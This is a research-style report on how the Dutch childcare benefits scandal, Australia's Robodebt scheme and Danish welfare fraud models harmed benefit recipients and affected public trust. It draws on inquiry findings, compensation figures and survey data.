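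The timing and the numbers are better reasons to think the model's share was limited. The agency was demanding huge repayments years before 2013. The model selected almost 93,000 applications from just over 80,000 people. Only about 26,000 of the applications were for childcare allowance, and about 5,500 of the people were recognised victims. That is around 13% of the 43,175 parents the state had recognised at a later count, and because that count is later, the true share may be somewhat higher. Some of those 5,500 would have got into trouble even without the model.

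The rent allowance cases suggest that being selected by the model was not enough on its own to ruin someone. For both allowances, caseworkers reduced or stopped 60% to 70% of the selected applications. But 12% of the childcare cases received the "intent or gross negligence" label, compared with 1% of the rent cases, probably because childcare debts were larger and more of them exceeded the amount that triggered the label.

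The model's selections led to a correction 60% to 70% of the time, but that rate may overstate its accuracy. In a 2021 Tweede Kamer letter, the state secretary admitted that caseworkers had wrongly cut allowances when documents did not arrive or the agency failed to record them properly. Each wrong cut would make the model look more accurate. The agency also used cases the model had selected as new training examples, so the model could learn to flag people who struggled with paperwork.

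Officials also discriminated without the model. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that staff looking for organised fraud searched applicants by nationality, and in two investigations requested a list of everyone with a particular nationality. The tax office also admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*. That scrutiny must have come from outside the model, because a second nationality was never one of its indicators.

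The model's scores helped to start a handful of group fraud investigations, according to findings by the accounting firm PwC summarised in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023). In one, the agency investigated 41 people and stopped at least one allowance for 15 of them. Staff did not record every internal request for scores, so the full effect is unknown.

On this evidence, the model probably had more effect on which people suffered than on how many. The agency based the number of applications it checked on how many caseworkers were free. Without the model, those caseworkers would have checked other people under the same rules. But the model directed a brutal process towards people who were poor, single or without Dutch nationality, and that is a serious harm in itself. Responsibility for the brutality lies mainly with those who made, applied and upheld the rules.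 The inquiry's report to the Tweede Kamer concluded that members of parliament had neglected their duty as lawmakers and had spurred on the harsh fraud policy.

### The victims and the bill

A first parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, withdrew as Labour leader, and the cabinet then resigned on 15 January 2021. Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister.

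More than 69,000 people applied to the compensation scheme, and in February 2026 the government told the Dutch parliament that it had assessed them all by the end of 2025. The tax museum gives a figure of 43,175 recognised parents, as of about six years after the state first promised some of them a solution. That is well above VU Amsterdam's estimate of 26,000 wrongly accused parents, presumably because the scheme also covers parents who were never accused but were harmed by the all-or-nothing rule.

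Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. The number who would have stayed without the scandal is harder to establish. An official committee concluded in 2025 that the scandal was a major cause of removals. The data in an earlier study by Statistics Netherlands (CBS) could not distinguish a family's debt of €1,500 from one of €50,000, although the size of the debt may matter a great deal.

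The compensation operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. That is about €160,000 per recognised parent, including running costs, and nearly a third of what the Netherlands spends on all its allowances in a year. The government expected to need no more than €11.6 billion in total and aimed to finish by the end of 2027. Reclaiming only what parents owed would have brought in less money at first but cost far less overall.

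The trouble started with paying allowances as advances, and every monthly allowance is still an advance, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025).

### What happened to trust in parliament and government

Statistics Netherlands has measured trust in the same way since 2012. CBS's *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012* gives these shares of people aged 15 and over with a high or fair degree of trust, in per cent:

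| | Parliament (lower house) | Politicians | Civil servants | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 36.3 | – | 44.3 | 39.2 |
| 2013 | 31.5 | – | 40.8 | 34.3 |
| 2014 | 34.6 | – | 41.9 | 36.4 |
| 2015 | 34.4 | – | 42.3 | 35.8 |
| 2016 | 36.9 | 27.5 | 42.6 | 36.0 |
| 2017 | 40.8 | 31.6 | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| 2018 | 42.1 | 32.1 | 46.6 | 45.2 |
| 2019 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| 2020 | 53.2 | 39.7 | 49.7 | 48.1 |
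| 2021 | 42.4 | 33.3 | 46.2 | 53.4 |
| 2022 | 30.4 | 23.8 | 42.5 | 48.7 |
| 2023 | 29.0 | 23.8 | 44.0 | 47.1 |
| 2024 | 31.3 | 25.1 | 47.4 | 49.7 |
| 2025 | 24.6 | 21.2 | 47.1 | 51.5 |

Trust in parliament fell by 11 points between 2020 and 2021, the year the cabinet resigned. But 2020 is a poor baseline, because the pandemic had just begun and people tend to rally behind their institutions when an outside threat appears. Compared with 2019, trust in parliament in 2021 was 2 points higher and trust in civil servants was unchanged. That year is an imperfect baseline too, because the scandal was already in the news. Trust did collapse below its usual level in 2022, but neither comparison shows that happening in 2021.

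According to CBS's *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low*, trust in parliament was 44% just before the pandemic and 58% in the last quarter of 2020. It fell to 53% in the first quarter of 2021, when the cabinet resigned over the scandal, and to 41% in the second. The larger drop came after the March election, when the parties were failing to form a new government. By the end of 2022, trust was down to 25%.

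The Netherlands Institute for Social Research (SCP) recorded a similar fall in approval of the government. The share giving it a passing grade fell from two thirds in October 2020 to 46% in April 2021, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Much less confidence in Dutch politics after allowance scandal, stalling formation* (2021). It had been about half in January 2020, before the pandemic, so the 20-point fall left approval only a few points below its earlier level.

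In the institute's report, *Burgerperspectieven 2021*, Miltenburg, Den Ridder and colleagues (2021) add that people often gave the stalled coalition talks and the political aftermath of the scandal as reasons for the fall in trust. Over the same months, people became less pessimistic about the country's direction and more optimistic about the economy, so a general bad mood cannot explain the fall.

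Two polls on trust in the government as a whole also suggest that it kept falling after the scandal's peak. I&O Research (2021) found that trust fell from 53% in early March to 47% in May, well after the resignation. By September, people were also blaming housing, health care and climate policy. Ipsos (2021) concluded that there was no single clear reason for the decline, though many people named the scandal.

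### What people said about the scandal itself

The strongest evidence that the scandal affected trust comes from asking people directly. Kanne and Driessen (2021) surveyed 1,448 people on 1 and 2 March 2021 for *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties*, and 71% said the scandal had lowered their trust in government. Fewer said the same about the earthquakes caused by gas extraction in Groningen and the slow repairs that followed (51%), or about the handling of the pandemic (36%).

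Some of the 71% who said the scandal had lowered their trust still trusted the government. In the same survey, 53% said they trusted it, so at least 24% of respondents must have given both answers. People may also use such a question to express disapproval, and they had just read a reminder of the scandal. The result is better evidence that people cared about the scandal than of how much it changed their trust.

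Respondents' explanations fit the earlier finding that a policy reveals more about an institution than a single event does. Many wrote that the scandal was a structural fault in how the state treats its citizens, not an isolated incident. Of those who wanted further consequences, 59% wanted a more humane government and 57% wanted an end to ethnic profiling. The survey had no answer option about software, so it can't show whether respondents blamed the algorithm.

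Differences between parties give mixed support to the idea that people who trust the government more lose less trust after a scandal. Voters for the governing parties VVD and CDA trusted the government more than average, and fewer of them had lost trust because of the scandal. Voters for Labour and for D66, which was also in government, were trusting too, but the scandal had lowered their trust more often. These voters reported their trust after the scandal, so their earlier level of trust is unknown.

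Officials probably damaged trust further by giving wrong information. In July 2017, the tax authority told the data protection authority that it held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants. It admitted in April 2019 that this was wrong or incomplete. In December 2021, the state secretary told parliament that the agency's group fraud investigations had not used the model's scores, and had to correct this four months later. In the nuclear plant experiments, people punished concealment much more than an admitted mistake.

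### Is there a causal estimate?

No study seems to have separated the scandal's effect on trust from that of other causes. *Vertrouwen in de politiek* (Van der Meer and Den Ridder, 2025), a research review written for parliament, attributes the low trust since 2021 to several problems. The childcare and Groningen scandals damaged the idea that the state is impartial. Politicians failed to solve problems with housing, nitrogen pollution and migration. From April 2021, they also spent much of their time quarrelling.

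The scandal came out in stages over more than three years, so it is hard to compare people interviewed just before and just after the news, a method that worked for the Bárcenas leak in Spain. The nearest substitute is to look at the quarter in which the cabinet resigned, when trust in parliament fell by 5 points and trust in politicians by 3. Some of that fall was probably the pandemic effect wearing off, but a quarterly comparison also leaves out any trust lost before 2021 and any slow effect afterwards. The scandal may also have made people judge later failures more harshly.

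Van der Meer and Den Ridder call the result a crisis of reliability, not of trust, meaning that people had good reasons to think worse of politicians. If they are right, some of the lost trust was a correction. Their argument also implies that small scandals have temporary effects unless people come to see them as part of a pattern, as many Dutch people did here.

The OECD's surveys cannot settle the question because the first one took place in 2021, after the resignation. Trust in the national government fell from 49% in 2021 to 44% in 2023 and 39% in 2025. The fall from 2021 to 2023 was about twice the average for countries with data. People had other reasons to lose trust in those years, so the later figures are even weaker evidence of the scandal's effect. Eurobarometer recorded a 25-point rise in trust in the Dutch government by spring 2026, which shows that such losses need not be permanent.

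### Why judges and civil servants kept more trust

Judges and civil servants were much more directly involved in the harm than most politicians, yet they kept more trust. The share of people with confidence in judges rose from 77% in 2020 to 79% in 2021, according to NL Times' *Confidence in Dutch parliament fell sharply during second Covid year* (2022). The highest administrative court apologised in 2021 for failing to protect parents. In 2022 confidence in judges was back at 77%. Trust in civil servants fell by 7 points between 2020 and 2022, while trust in parliament fell by 23 points. By 2024 trust in civil servants was slightly above its 2019 level.

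The survey questions may be part of the explanation. People asked about "judges" probably think of criminal trials before benefit appeals, and "civil servants" includes the person who renews their passport. Neither question measures trust in the benefits agency or the court that let parents down, so a large loss of trust in either could barely affect these figures.

Blame also fell on the politicians, who held political responsibility. The cabinet resigned on television and was not replaced for months, while the caseworkers and judges stayed anonymous. Civil servants also take no part in coalition quarrels, which would explain why trust in them recovered while trust in politicians stayed low.

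Most people's own dealings with the state went on as before. According to the OECD, 72% of Dutch people in 2023 thought officials would treat a benefit application fairly, compared with an OECD average of 52%, even though a government had fallen nearly three years earlier over unfair treatment of benefit applicants. Among Dutch people who had used an administrative service, 78% were satisfied with it, compared with an average of 66%. However, the OECD found that trust in the civil service fell from 52% in 2023 to 47% in 2025, while Statistics Netherlands found a rise over the same period, so the recovery is less certain than the Statistics Netherlands figures alone suggest.

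Lasting trust in judges appears to have softened the scandal's effect, but it may have survived because few people knew what the judges had done. If so, it is weak evidence that the courts deserved it. Trust was also lower among those with the most reason to need a court's protection from the state. In 2022, 62% of people with only primary education trusted the judiciary, compared with 90% of those with a master's degree or doctorate.

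### Trust among the victims

National surveys include too few victims to show much about how the scandal affected their trust. A sample of 1,448 adults would include about four parents recognised as victims. Even if all 43,175 of these parents had gone from complete trust to none, the national figure would have fallen by only about 0.3 percentage points.

In July 2021, the members of parliament Azarkan and Van Raan proposed that the government measure trust among affected parents every quarter, because many of them had none (*Motie van de leden Azarkan en Van Raan*, 2021). No such series seems to have been published. VU Amsterdam says the damage to trust in the tax authority was especially great among people who suffered discrimination, but gives no figures. So there is the least data on the group in which the betrayal account predicts the largest loss of trust.

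Victims' accounts suggest a loss of trust that a 0-to-10 scale would describe badly. Parents quoted by the Belasting & Douane Museum recall being terrified by the sound of the letterbox. A parent too afraid to open an official envelope will also miss a warning that could prevent the next debt. These testimonies were selected for an exhibition, so they cannot show how common the fear is.

One parent described how other people reacted to the accusation: "if the taxman says it, you must have done something wrong, right?" This is a harm of high trust that opinion polls don't measure. When most people expect the tax authority to be competent and honest, neighbours, employers and relatives are more likely to believe its false accusations. Trust protected the state's reputation partly to the detriment of the accused parents, who may have lost support that parents wrongly accused by a notoriously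 corrupt agency would have kept.

The state has tried to repair the relationship with money and apologies. From 2021, recognised parents received a letter of apology and a signed statement that they had not committed fraud, in a white envelope instead of the tax authority's usual blue one. The cabinet also promised each of them at least €30,000. EenVandaag polled 25,000 panel members just after the cabinet resigned and found that 64% had little confidence in the cabinet's wider reforms. Dozens wrote that they would believe it when they saw it.

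Many victims waited years for redress. The compensation organisation started work in 2020 and finished its assessments at the end of 2025, so a mother who received her first demand in 2009 could have waited 16 years for a decision. Some victims still need help with debts, housing or their health, and the government has agreed to let them register for it with their municipality until 1 September 2027, according to the Tweede Kamer.

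## What did Robodebt do to trust in Australia?

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to bill people for benefit debts that many of them did not owe. The scheme, known as Robodebt, affected about 433,000 people, roughly ten times the number of parents whom the Dutch state has recognised as victims of the childcare benefits scandal. National surveys show no lasting fall in trust afterwards, but the victims may still have lost trust. They were too few to move a national average far, and the pandemic, which began a few months after the scheme ended, could have obscured any effect.

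### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their fortnightly earnings to Centrelink, the benefits service, while employers reported wages to the tax office, usually as a total for a longer period. To compare the two records, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over that period, a method called income averaging.

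Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. She reports everything correctly. Her earnings for the year are $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Under simplified benefit rules, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight.

| | Actual income | Averaged income | Benefit she received | Benefit due on averaged income |
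|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | $2,000 | $1,000 | not claimed | not claimed |
| 13 fortnights on benefit | $0 | $1,000 | $500 | $50 |

The averaged figures make it look as if she hid $1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits and was overpaid $450 each time. She owes nothing, but the averaging gives her a debt of $5,850, which a 10% penalty raises to $6,435.

The software often averaged income over the employment dates the employer had given, so accurate dates would have prevented this woman's false debt, but they would not have helped a casual worker who earned $2,000 every other fortnight and claimed benefit in between. Because that worker was employed all year, averaging gives her exactly the same false debt. An expert who reported to the official inquiry explained on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that students were also at risk because the tax year and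 the academic year don't coincide.

Averaging works for someone with a steady wage, and the law allowed it in limited circumstances. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used it, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that it fitted. In 2014, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, compared debts calculated by averaging with those calculated by hand and found that just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage doesn't show how big the differences were, but it should have stopped anyone from treating an averaged figure as proof.

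### Who had to prove what

Under the old system, a mismatch between the two records was a reason to investigate. Compliance officers contacted the recipient, examined the file and used their legal powers to get details from employers. Under Robodebt, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the employer's figure was enough to justify a debt, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Recipients had to go online and explain the mismatch. If they didn't reply, or their reply didn't explain it, the software averaged the figure and raised the debt. The department wanted as little human involvement on its side as possible.

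Disproving a debt could require payslips from five years earlier, which nobody had told recipients to keep. *Beyond the bubble that is Robodebt* (Braithwaite, 2020) reports that some notices went back seven years. By then, an employer might have closed. The notices did not explain how the software had calculated the debt. Many people found it easier to pay because the phone lines and online portal were overloaded.

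The department could deduct the money from a person's current benefit, or take it from their tax refund or bank account. It also automated most of its orders to banks and the tax office. In January 2017, a Centrelink worker told a journalist that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already provided.

Removing the human checks also let the department pursue many more cases. It had been reviewing about 20,000 mismatches for each financial year. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three years, or about 14 times as many per year. The inquiry thought the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the real overpayments. A larger share of the new cases would therefore have been false positives. The scheme's pilot results implied that 60% of its planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

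None of this involved machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry, which described a rigid system of business rules that would stay in place until a person changed them. Robodebt's decisions were still more automated than those in the Dutch scandal, where caseworkers decided every application the model selected. The legal faults also differed, though more advanced software would have fixed neither. Dutch courts had for years upheld the rule that made small errors ruinous, whereas the Australian department ignored a legal requirement to use people's actual fortnightly income.

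### Warnings, court cases and refunds

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said officials would not change how they assessed income. In 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Those rulings stayed private, and the government did not bring an appeal, which would have been heard in public.

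Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then took a client's case to the Federal Court and won. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, more than two years after the problems became obvious. In 2020 it agreed to cancel the debts and refund the money.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) states that the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion, about $4,100 per person. It collected about $751 million from 381,000 people, almost nine in ten of those it pursued. Some of them presumably paid because they trusted the department's calculations. If so, their trust made the error more expensive for them, much as trust in the Dutch tax authority made its accusations more believable. But the department could also take money without consent, so we can't tell from these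 figures how many people believed they owed it.

Victims have won compensation in two settlements. The first, in 2021, paid about $112 million, or roughly $300 for each person from whom the government had taken money. The official inquiry later published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. The government agreed to the second settlement in 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to $475 million in compensation, of which $35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs.

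Most people who made payments on false debts can choose a fixed sum of $1,750 or apply for more with evidence of their losses. Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, says in *New robodebt class action settlement* that the administrators expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, up to 13 years after the first false debts.

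Refunds and settlements total about $1.4 billion, or about $3,300 for each person with a false debt. The Dutch operation has cost about €160,000 per recognised parent. This difference has little to do with trust, because Dutch debts were often many times larger and Dutch compensation is more generous. Correction was also easier in Australia because the error was a faulty rule, so the government could search its records for every debt that used averaging.

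The harm was serious even though the bill was smaller. Some people with Robodebts died by suicide, and Beach refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after losing someone close to them in this way.

### What the Royal Commission found

A new government set up a Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, in August 2022. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, some on regulating automated decisions. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government that introduced Robodebt had expected the wider budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme, but had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size. The evidence before the Commission was that there was very little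 welfare fraud, though ministers had talked as if it was common.

The Commission's findings about ministers and officials bear on trust because they concern honesty as well as competence. It found that Scott Morrison, social services minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, failed to ask why a legal warning had disappeared and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. It also found that Alan Tudge, human services minister from 2016, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems. Officials, it found, had deceived the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during an inquiry in 2017.

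The Commission therefore described concealment, which is worse than a calculation error. If Australians punish concealment as heavily as participants in the nuclear plant experiments did, Robodebt should have reduced trust a lot, at least among people who followed the Commission's findings.

### Accountability in 2025 and 2026

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), Australia's federal corruption watchdog. The NACC at first declined to investigate (Open Forum, *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”*) and only began in April 2025. On 11 March 2026 it published its finding that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials during preparation of the 2015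 Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

The inquiry found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the inquiry blamed the departments for Morrison not realising their advice was misleading. This doesn't contradict the Royal Commission, because a minister can neglect a duty without being corrupt.

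Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that prosecutors could not use key admissions made to the commission, and that the remaining evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The anti-corruption commission made no recommendations because the government had already acted on the relevant ones from the Royal Commission.

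Felicity de Somerville, who lost $11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, called the decision not to seek charges "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026). The Greens, a smaller party in parliament, said the scheme's "architects" had escaped, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026). The 2026 outcome may matter as much as the original debts to people who judge a state by whether it punishes wrongdoing. Most of the available trust figures are too old to show any effect of that outcome.

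### What happened to national trust

The best series on trust in Australian services is a monthly survey that began in March 2019. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2025) reports more than 15,000 responses from July 2024 to June 2025. In that year 62% of people trusted public services and 12% distrusted them. Trust was up from 58% a year earlier and back at its pandemic peak.

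The survey provides little evidence that the Royal Commission's findings temporarily lowered trust, although the 58% comes from the year after it reported. People whose trust had since risen usually mentioned shorter waits, better websites and more helpful staff, and most respondents explained changes in their trust by their own experience of services. Even if the Royal Commission did cause a fall, trust was back at its previous high within about two years.

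The OECD's figures show no collapse either, but they are a poor test of whether Robodebt damaged trust in the state. Trust in the federal government rose from 46% in 2023 to 51% in 2025 and was well above average both times. The government that ran Robodebt had lost power in 2022, and its opponents commissioned the inquiry. Someone furious about the scheme could have trusted the new government more for exposing it.

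Ratings of the benefits service itself should be more revealing. These are the shares of users who were satisfied with several federal services in 2025:

| Service | Satisfied |
|---|---|
| Foreign affairs department, which issues passports | 84% |
| Medicare (public health insurance) | 79% |
| Tax office | 77% |
| **Centrelink** | **65%** |
| National Disability Insurance Scheme | 56% |
| Child Support | 55% |

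Centrelink scores much lower than Medicare on satisfaction, although the same agency runs both. The disability and child support services score lower still, so Robodebt may not explain the gap. People may be less satisfied with services that assess their needs or decide how much money they get. The tax office, which supplied Robodebt's data and handed over people's refunds, scores almost as well as Medicare. Satisfaction also differs from trust, since 28% of people who distrusted public services were still satisfied with them.

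Centrelink was one of five services whose trust or satisfaction score rose by more than five points in 2025. A 51-year-old woman said she trusted public services more than she had a year earlier, when Centrelink staff kept giving her different information. Her trust had grown because she could now book a phone call and the people she spoke to were helpful. Her bad experience may have had nothing to do with Robodebt, but her account suggests that ordinary good service can win back some trust.

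### Why no fall is visible

Robodebt may have destroyed a great deal of trust among recipients without changing the national average much. Australia has roughly 20 million adults, so the 433,000 people with false debts were about 2% of them. If 62% of those people had trusted public services and all of that group stopped, the national figure would have fallen by only 1.3 points. If two relatives of each had also lost trust, it would have fallen by about 4 points, as much as it changed between 2024 and 2025. A fall that large would be easy to see unless something else raised trust at the same time.

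The pandemic may have hidden a fall in trust caused by Robodebt. The scheme stopped in November 2019, and the government agreed to refund the money in 2020, when people in many countries were rallying behind their institutions. The trust survey began less than a year before the scheme stopped, so it can't show how much people trusted public services before Robodebt began in 2015, or before the public outcry of early 2017. It could easily have missed a temporary fall. But the pandemic is a poor explanation for the 62% in 2025, long after the emergency had passed. If Robodebt was still lowering trust by several points then, something else must have raised it by as much.

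The effect on everyone else may also have been small, even though people probably knew about the scheme. "Robodebt" won a public vote for Australia's word of the year in 2019, and Braithwaite cites a poll from that year in which most people who had heard of the scheme wanted it shut down. But they could disapprove of it without expecting the state to treat them the same way. Many people look down on benefit recipients, and ministers had encouraged them to think of recipients as cheats.

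Robodebt did little damage to national trust in Australia, but a Nordic equivalent might do more. Because Australia's benefits are narrowly targeted, better-off voters could see the scheme as something that happened to other people. When a Danish agency miscalculates a benefit that families at most income levels receive, many more people will be affected or know somebody who was. But those voters might also make the government stop sooner. We can't tell from Australia's experience which effect is stronger.

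### Trust among recipients

Finding out what happened to recipients' trust should be easier in Australia than in the Netherlands. A random sample of 15,000 Australians would include about 300 people who had received a Robodebt, enough to detect a gap in trust of about six percentage points between them and everyone else. Researchers would need to ask respondents whether they had received a Robodebt, then compare those who had with people of similar income who had claimed benefits but not received one. Trust in public services is lower among people earning less than $1,250 a week (59%) than among those earning more (69%), so researchers who simply compared recipients with everyone else would mistake part of that gap for an effect of the scheme.

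The low number of registrations for the new settlement may be an indirect sign of lost trust. About 125,000 people registered, according to the broadcaster SBS, fewer than a third of those with false debts. The 2021 settlement did not require registration. Some of the people who didn't register probably thought $1,750 wasn't worth the trouble, or had moved and never received the notice. Others may not have wanted to open another message about Robodebt from the agency that runs Centrelink. If fear kept many people from registering, the loss of trust also cost victims part of their compensation.

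### Braithwaite's argument about integrity

Braithwaite wrote before the Royal Commission, but hers is the most developed argument that Robodebt did harm beyond its victims. Departments usually use the "integrity" of the welfare system to mean stopping claimants from cheating, but Braithwaite applies the word to the government. A government has integrity if its actions are coherent, if it pursues sound purposes by sound means, and if it listens to citizens and accepts responsibility for what it does. She argues that by continuing with Robodebt after so many warnings, the government undermined its own integrity and made itself less trustworthy.

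She then predicts that people whom the government has harmed will keep their distance from it and cooperate less. Some will turn to others for help and work, including in the underground economy, so the tax system is at particular risk.

The Royal Commission's evidence of deception strongly supports the first part of the argument because it shows that the government did not deserve trust, whether or not people trusted it. The second part is a prediction that national surveys neither confirm nor refute. As in Denmark, employers' reports to the tax office limit how much tax revenue a loss of trust can put at risk.

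But Robodebt may have encouraged people to avoid reported wages. The software could flag a casual worker only if an employer had told the tax office about her pay. Someone who did the same shifts for cash would not have appeared in the data, so the scheme penalised people for working in jobs that were reported. A recipient could conclude that cash work is safer even if her opinion of the government never changed. Researchers could test this by using tax and benefit records to compare people the software wrongly flagged with similar recipients it did not flag. If the flagged group later reported lower wages without claiming more in benefits, some of them had probably moved into undeclared work.

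## How are the Nordic welfare states using AI, and what has gone wrong?

The Nordic states use fixed rules to decide routine cases, risk scores to look for fraud and, increasingly, generative AI to help staff with paperwork. No Nordic AI failure has yet matched the scale of Robodebt. The main controversies concern fraud models in Denmark and Sweden that may single out migrants, women or people with unusual households. These controversies have not visibly reduced national trust, but the people these models flag may never find out that they were flagged. Denmark also plans to use AI to free up tens of thousands of public-sector posts, which will leave fewer people to notice mistakes.

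### Why these states are easy to automate

Nordic residents each have a personal identity number that public bodies use throughout their lives. In Denmark, this number appears in the tax, population and housing registers, so software can easily link their records. Without such a number, an agency comparing benefit claims with tax records has to match names, addresses and dates of birth, and will sometimes match the wrong people.

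Denmark also pays most of its benefits through one agency. In 2012 it created Udbetaling Danmark (UDK, or "Pay Out Denmark") to take over payments from the municipalities, and the pension institution ATP runs it. According to Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024), the government expected the change to cut administrative costs by 35%. In 2021 UDK paid about 241 billion kroner to 2.4 million people, an average of roughly 100,000 kroner each. The mother in Copenhagen would get both her child benefit and her housing support from UDK.

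People normally deal with UDK online, using a national electronic ID. In the most advanced form of this model, the state starts paying without an application once its registers show that a child has been born or a worker has turned 67.

The same features also spread mistakes. If the population register wrongly shows that the mother's former partner still lives with her, her housing support falls because the household seems to have two incomes, and she loses the extra child benefit for single parents. A fraud model may also flag her because she has been claiming as a single person. In a paper-based system, one clerk's mistake would probably have affected only one payment.

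Shared registers also make errors harder to notice. If two agencies collect the same fact separately and each gets it wrong 1% of the time, both will be wrong in only about one case in 10,000. If both copy it from a register that is wrong 1% of the time, both will have the same error in one case in 100. A caseworker who checks the mother's address against another agency's file may take a match as confirmation when both files contain the same mistake. But a correction can spread just as easily if somebody makes it in the shared register.

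Some people also cannot easily use compulsory digital services. Amnesty International found barriers for women in crisis shelters and for people with disabilities. Some people with disabilities have to share their personal data with an assistant to claim benefits. The evidence on shelters comes from only 25 caseworkers, so it can't show how common the problem is.

### Denmark's fraud models

UDK's Joint Data Unit links registers to look for fraud and error. The data cover where people live and have lived, citizenship, place of birth, family, housing, work, income, tax, health and education. They include people who receive no benefit but live with somebody who does. As of 2019, UDK reportedly used about 60 AI and machine-learning models on these data. The models produce what officials call a "wonder list" of people whose payments might be wrong, and human investigators then look into those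 cases.

One model, "Really Single", looks for people who claim a supplement for living alone but may have a partner. GIJN's *How We Did It*, an account by Amnesty's research team, reports that the model relies heavily on measures of housing and of how "atypical" a person's living arrangements are. The researchers argue that it could single out people with more than two children, older people who live with others, and multigenerational households, which are common among migrants. Danish law does not clearly define what counts as atypical.

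Another model, "Model Abroad", is meant to find people who have moved away but kept their Danish benefits. It scores the strength of a person's ties to other countries, based on factors such as past residence abroad, border crossings, marital status, number of children, and property or vehicles abroad. UDK uses the score to narrow its search, though it states in its documents that the score does not directly identify suspected fraud. The agency gives priority to people with medium or strong ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Amnesty International calls this direct discrimination by nationality, ethnicity and migration status.

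The agency has an obvious reason to look at foreign ties, since someone with a house in another country is more likely to live there. But a real statistical link can justify much less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people receive a supplement for single parents. Of these, 90,000 live in ordinary households, and 1% of them have a hidden partner. The other 10,000 live in unusual households, and 2% of them do. The agency has staff to check 10,000 people.

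| Whom the agency checks | Frauds found | Honest people checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people at random | 110 | 9,890 |
| Everyone in an unusual household | 200 | 9,800 |

Compared with checking recipients at random, targeting unusual households nearly doubles the number of frauds found, which an agency could reasonably report as a success. It still misses 900 of the 1,100 frauds. The number of honest people who come under suspicion hardly changes, but they all belong to the same tenth of recipients. An honest single mother who lives with her parents is certain to be checked, while a random draw would have given her a one in ten chance.

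### What Amnesty found and how the authorities replied

Amnesty International worked on the case from May 2022 to April 2024. Its researchers held 34 interviews, some with officials and data scientists, and ran focus groups with 12 people with disabilities. They also interviewed six women who had come to Denmark as refugees and received benefits. Several people described constant checks as a serious strain, and one compared being investigated to "sitting at the end of the gun".

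These testimonies show that some people are harmed, but not how common the harm is, because civil society groups helped recruit the participants. The GIJN account adds that the team struggled to find people willing to talk because many feared reprisals from the authorities, so some Danes on benefits evidently don't share their country's confidence in the state.

The technical evidence is also incomplete. UDK supplied redacted documents on the design of some models but refused to release code or data, arguing that the data were too sensitive and that details would help fraudsters. The researchers also asked for a demographic breakdown of the people the models had flagged. UDK replied that it did not hold such data and that it overwrites its record of high-risk cases. The report therefore makes a strong case that the models could discriminate, but a weaker case that they have. It does not include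 a count of migrants wrongly flagged or an estimate of how often flags are correct.

UDK rejected the central accusation. It said its controls are proportionate, comply with Danish and European law, and have a clear purpose, which is to make sure people receive the correct benefits. It also denied that the models amount to "social scoring", which the EU's AI Act bans. Amnesty International replied that UDK had given no detailed evidence or independent assessment to support this.

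UDK's missing records weaken its own defence as much as the accusation, because an agency that doesn't know which groups its models flag cannot know that they treat those groups fairly. UDK could keep such statistics without publishing anything useful to a fraudster. The Dutch tax authority, by contrast, had enough old data to compare the recipients its model selected with others, years after the harm.

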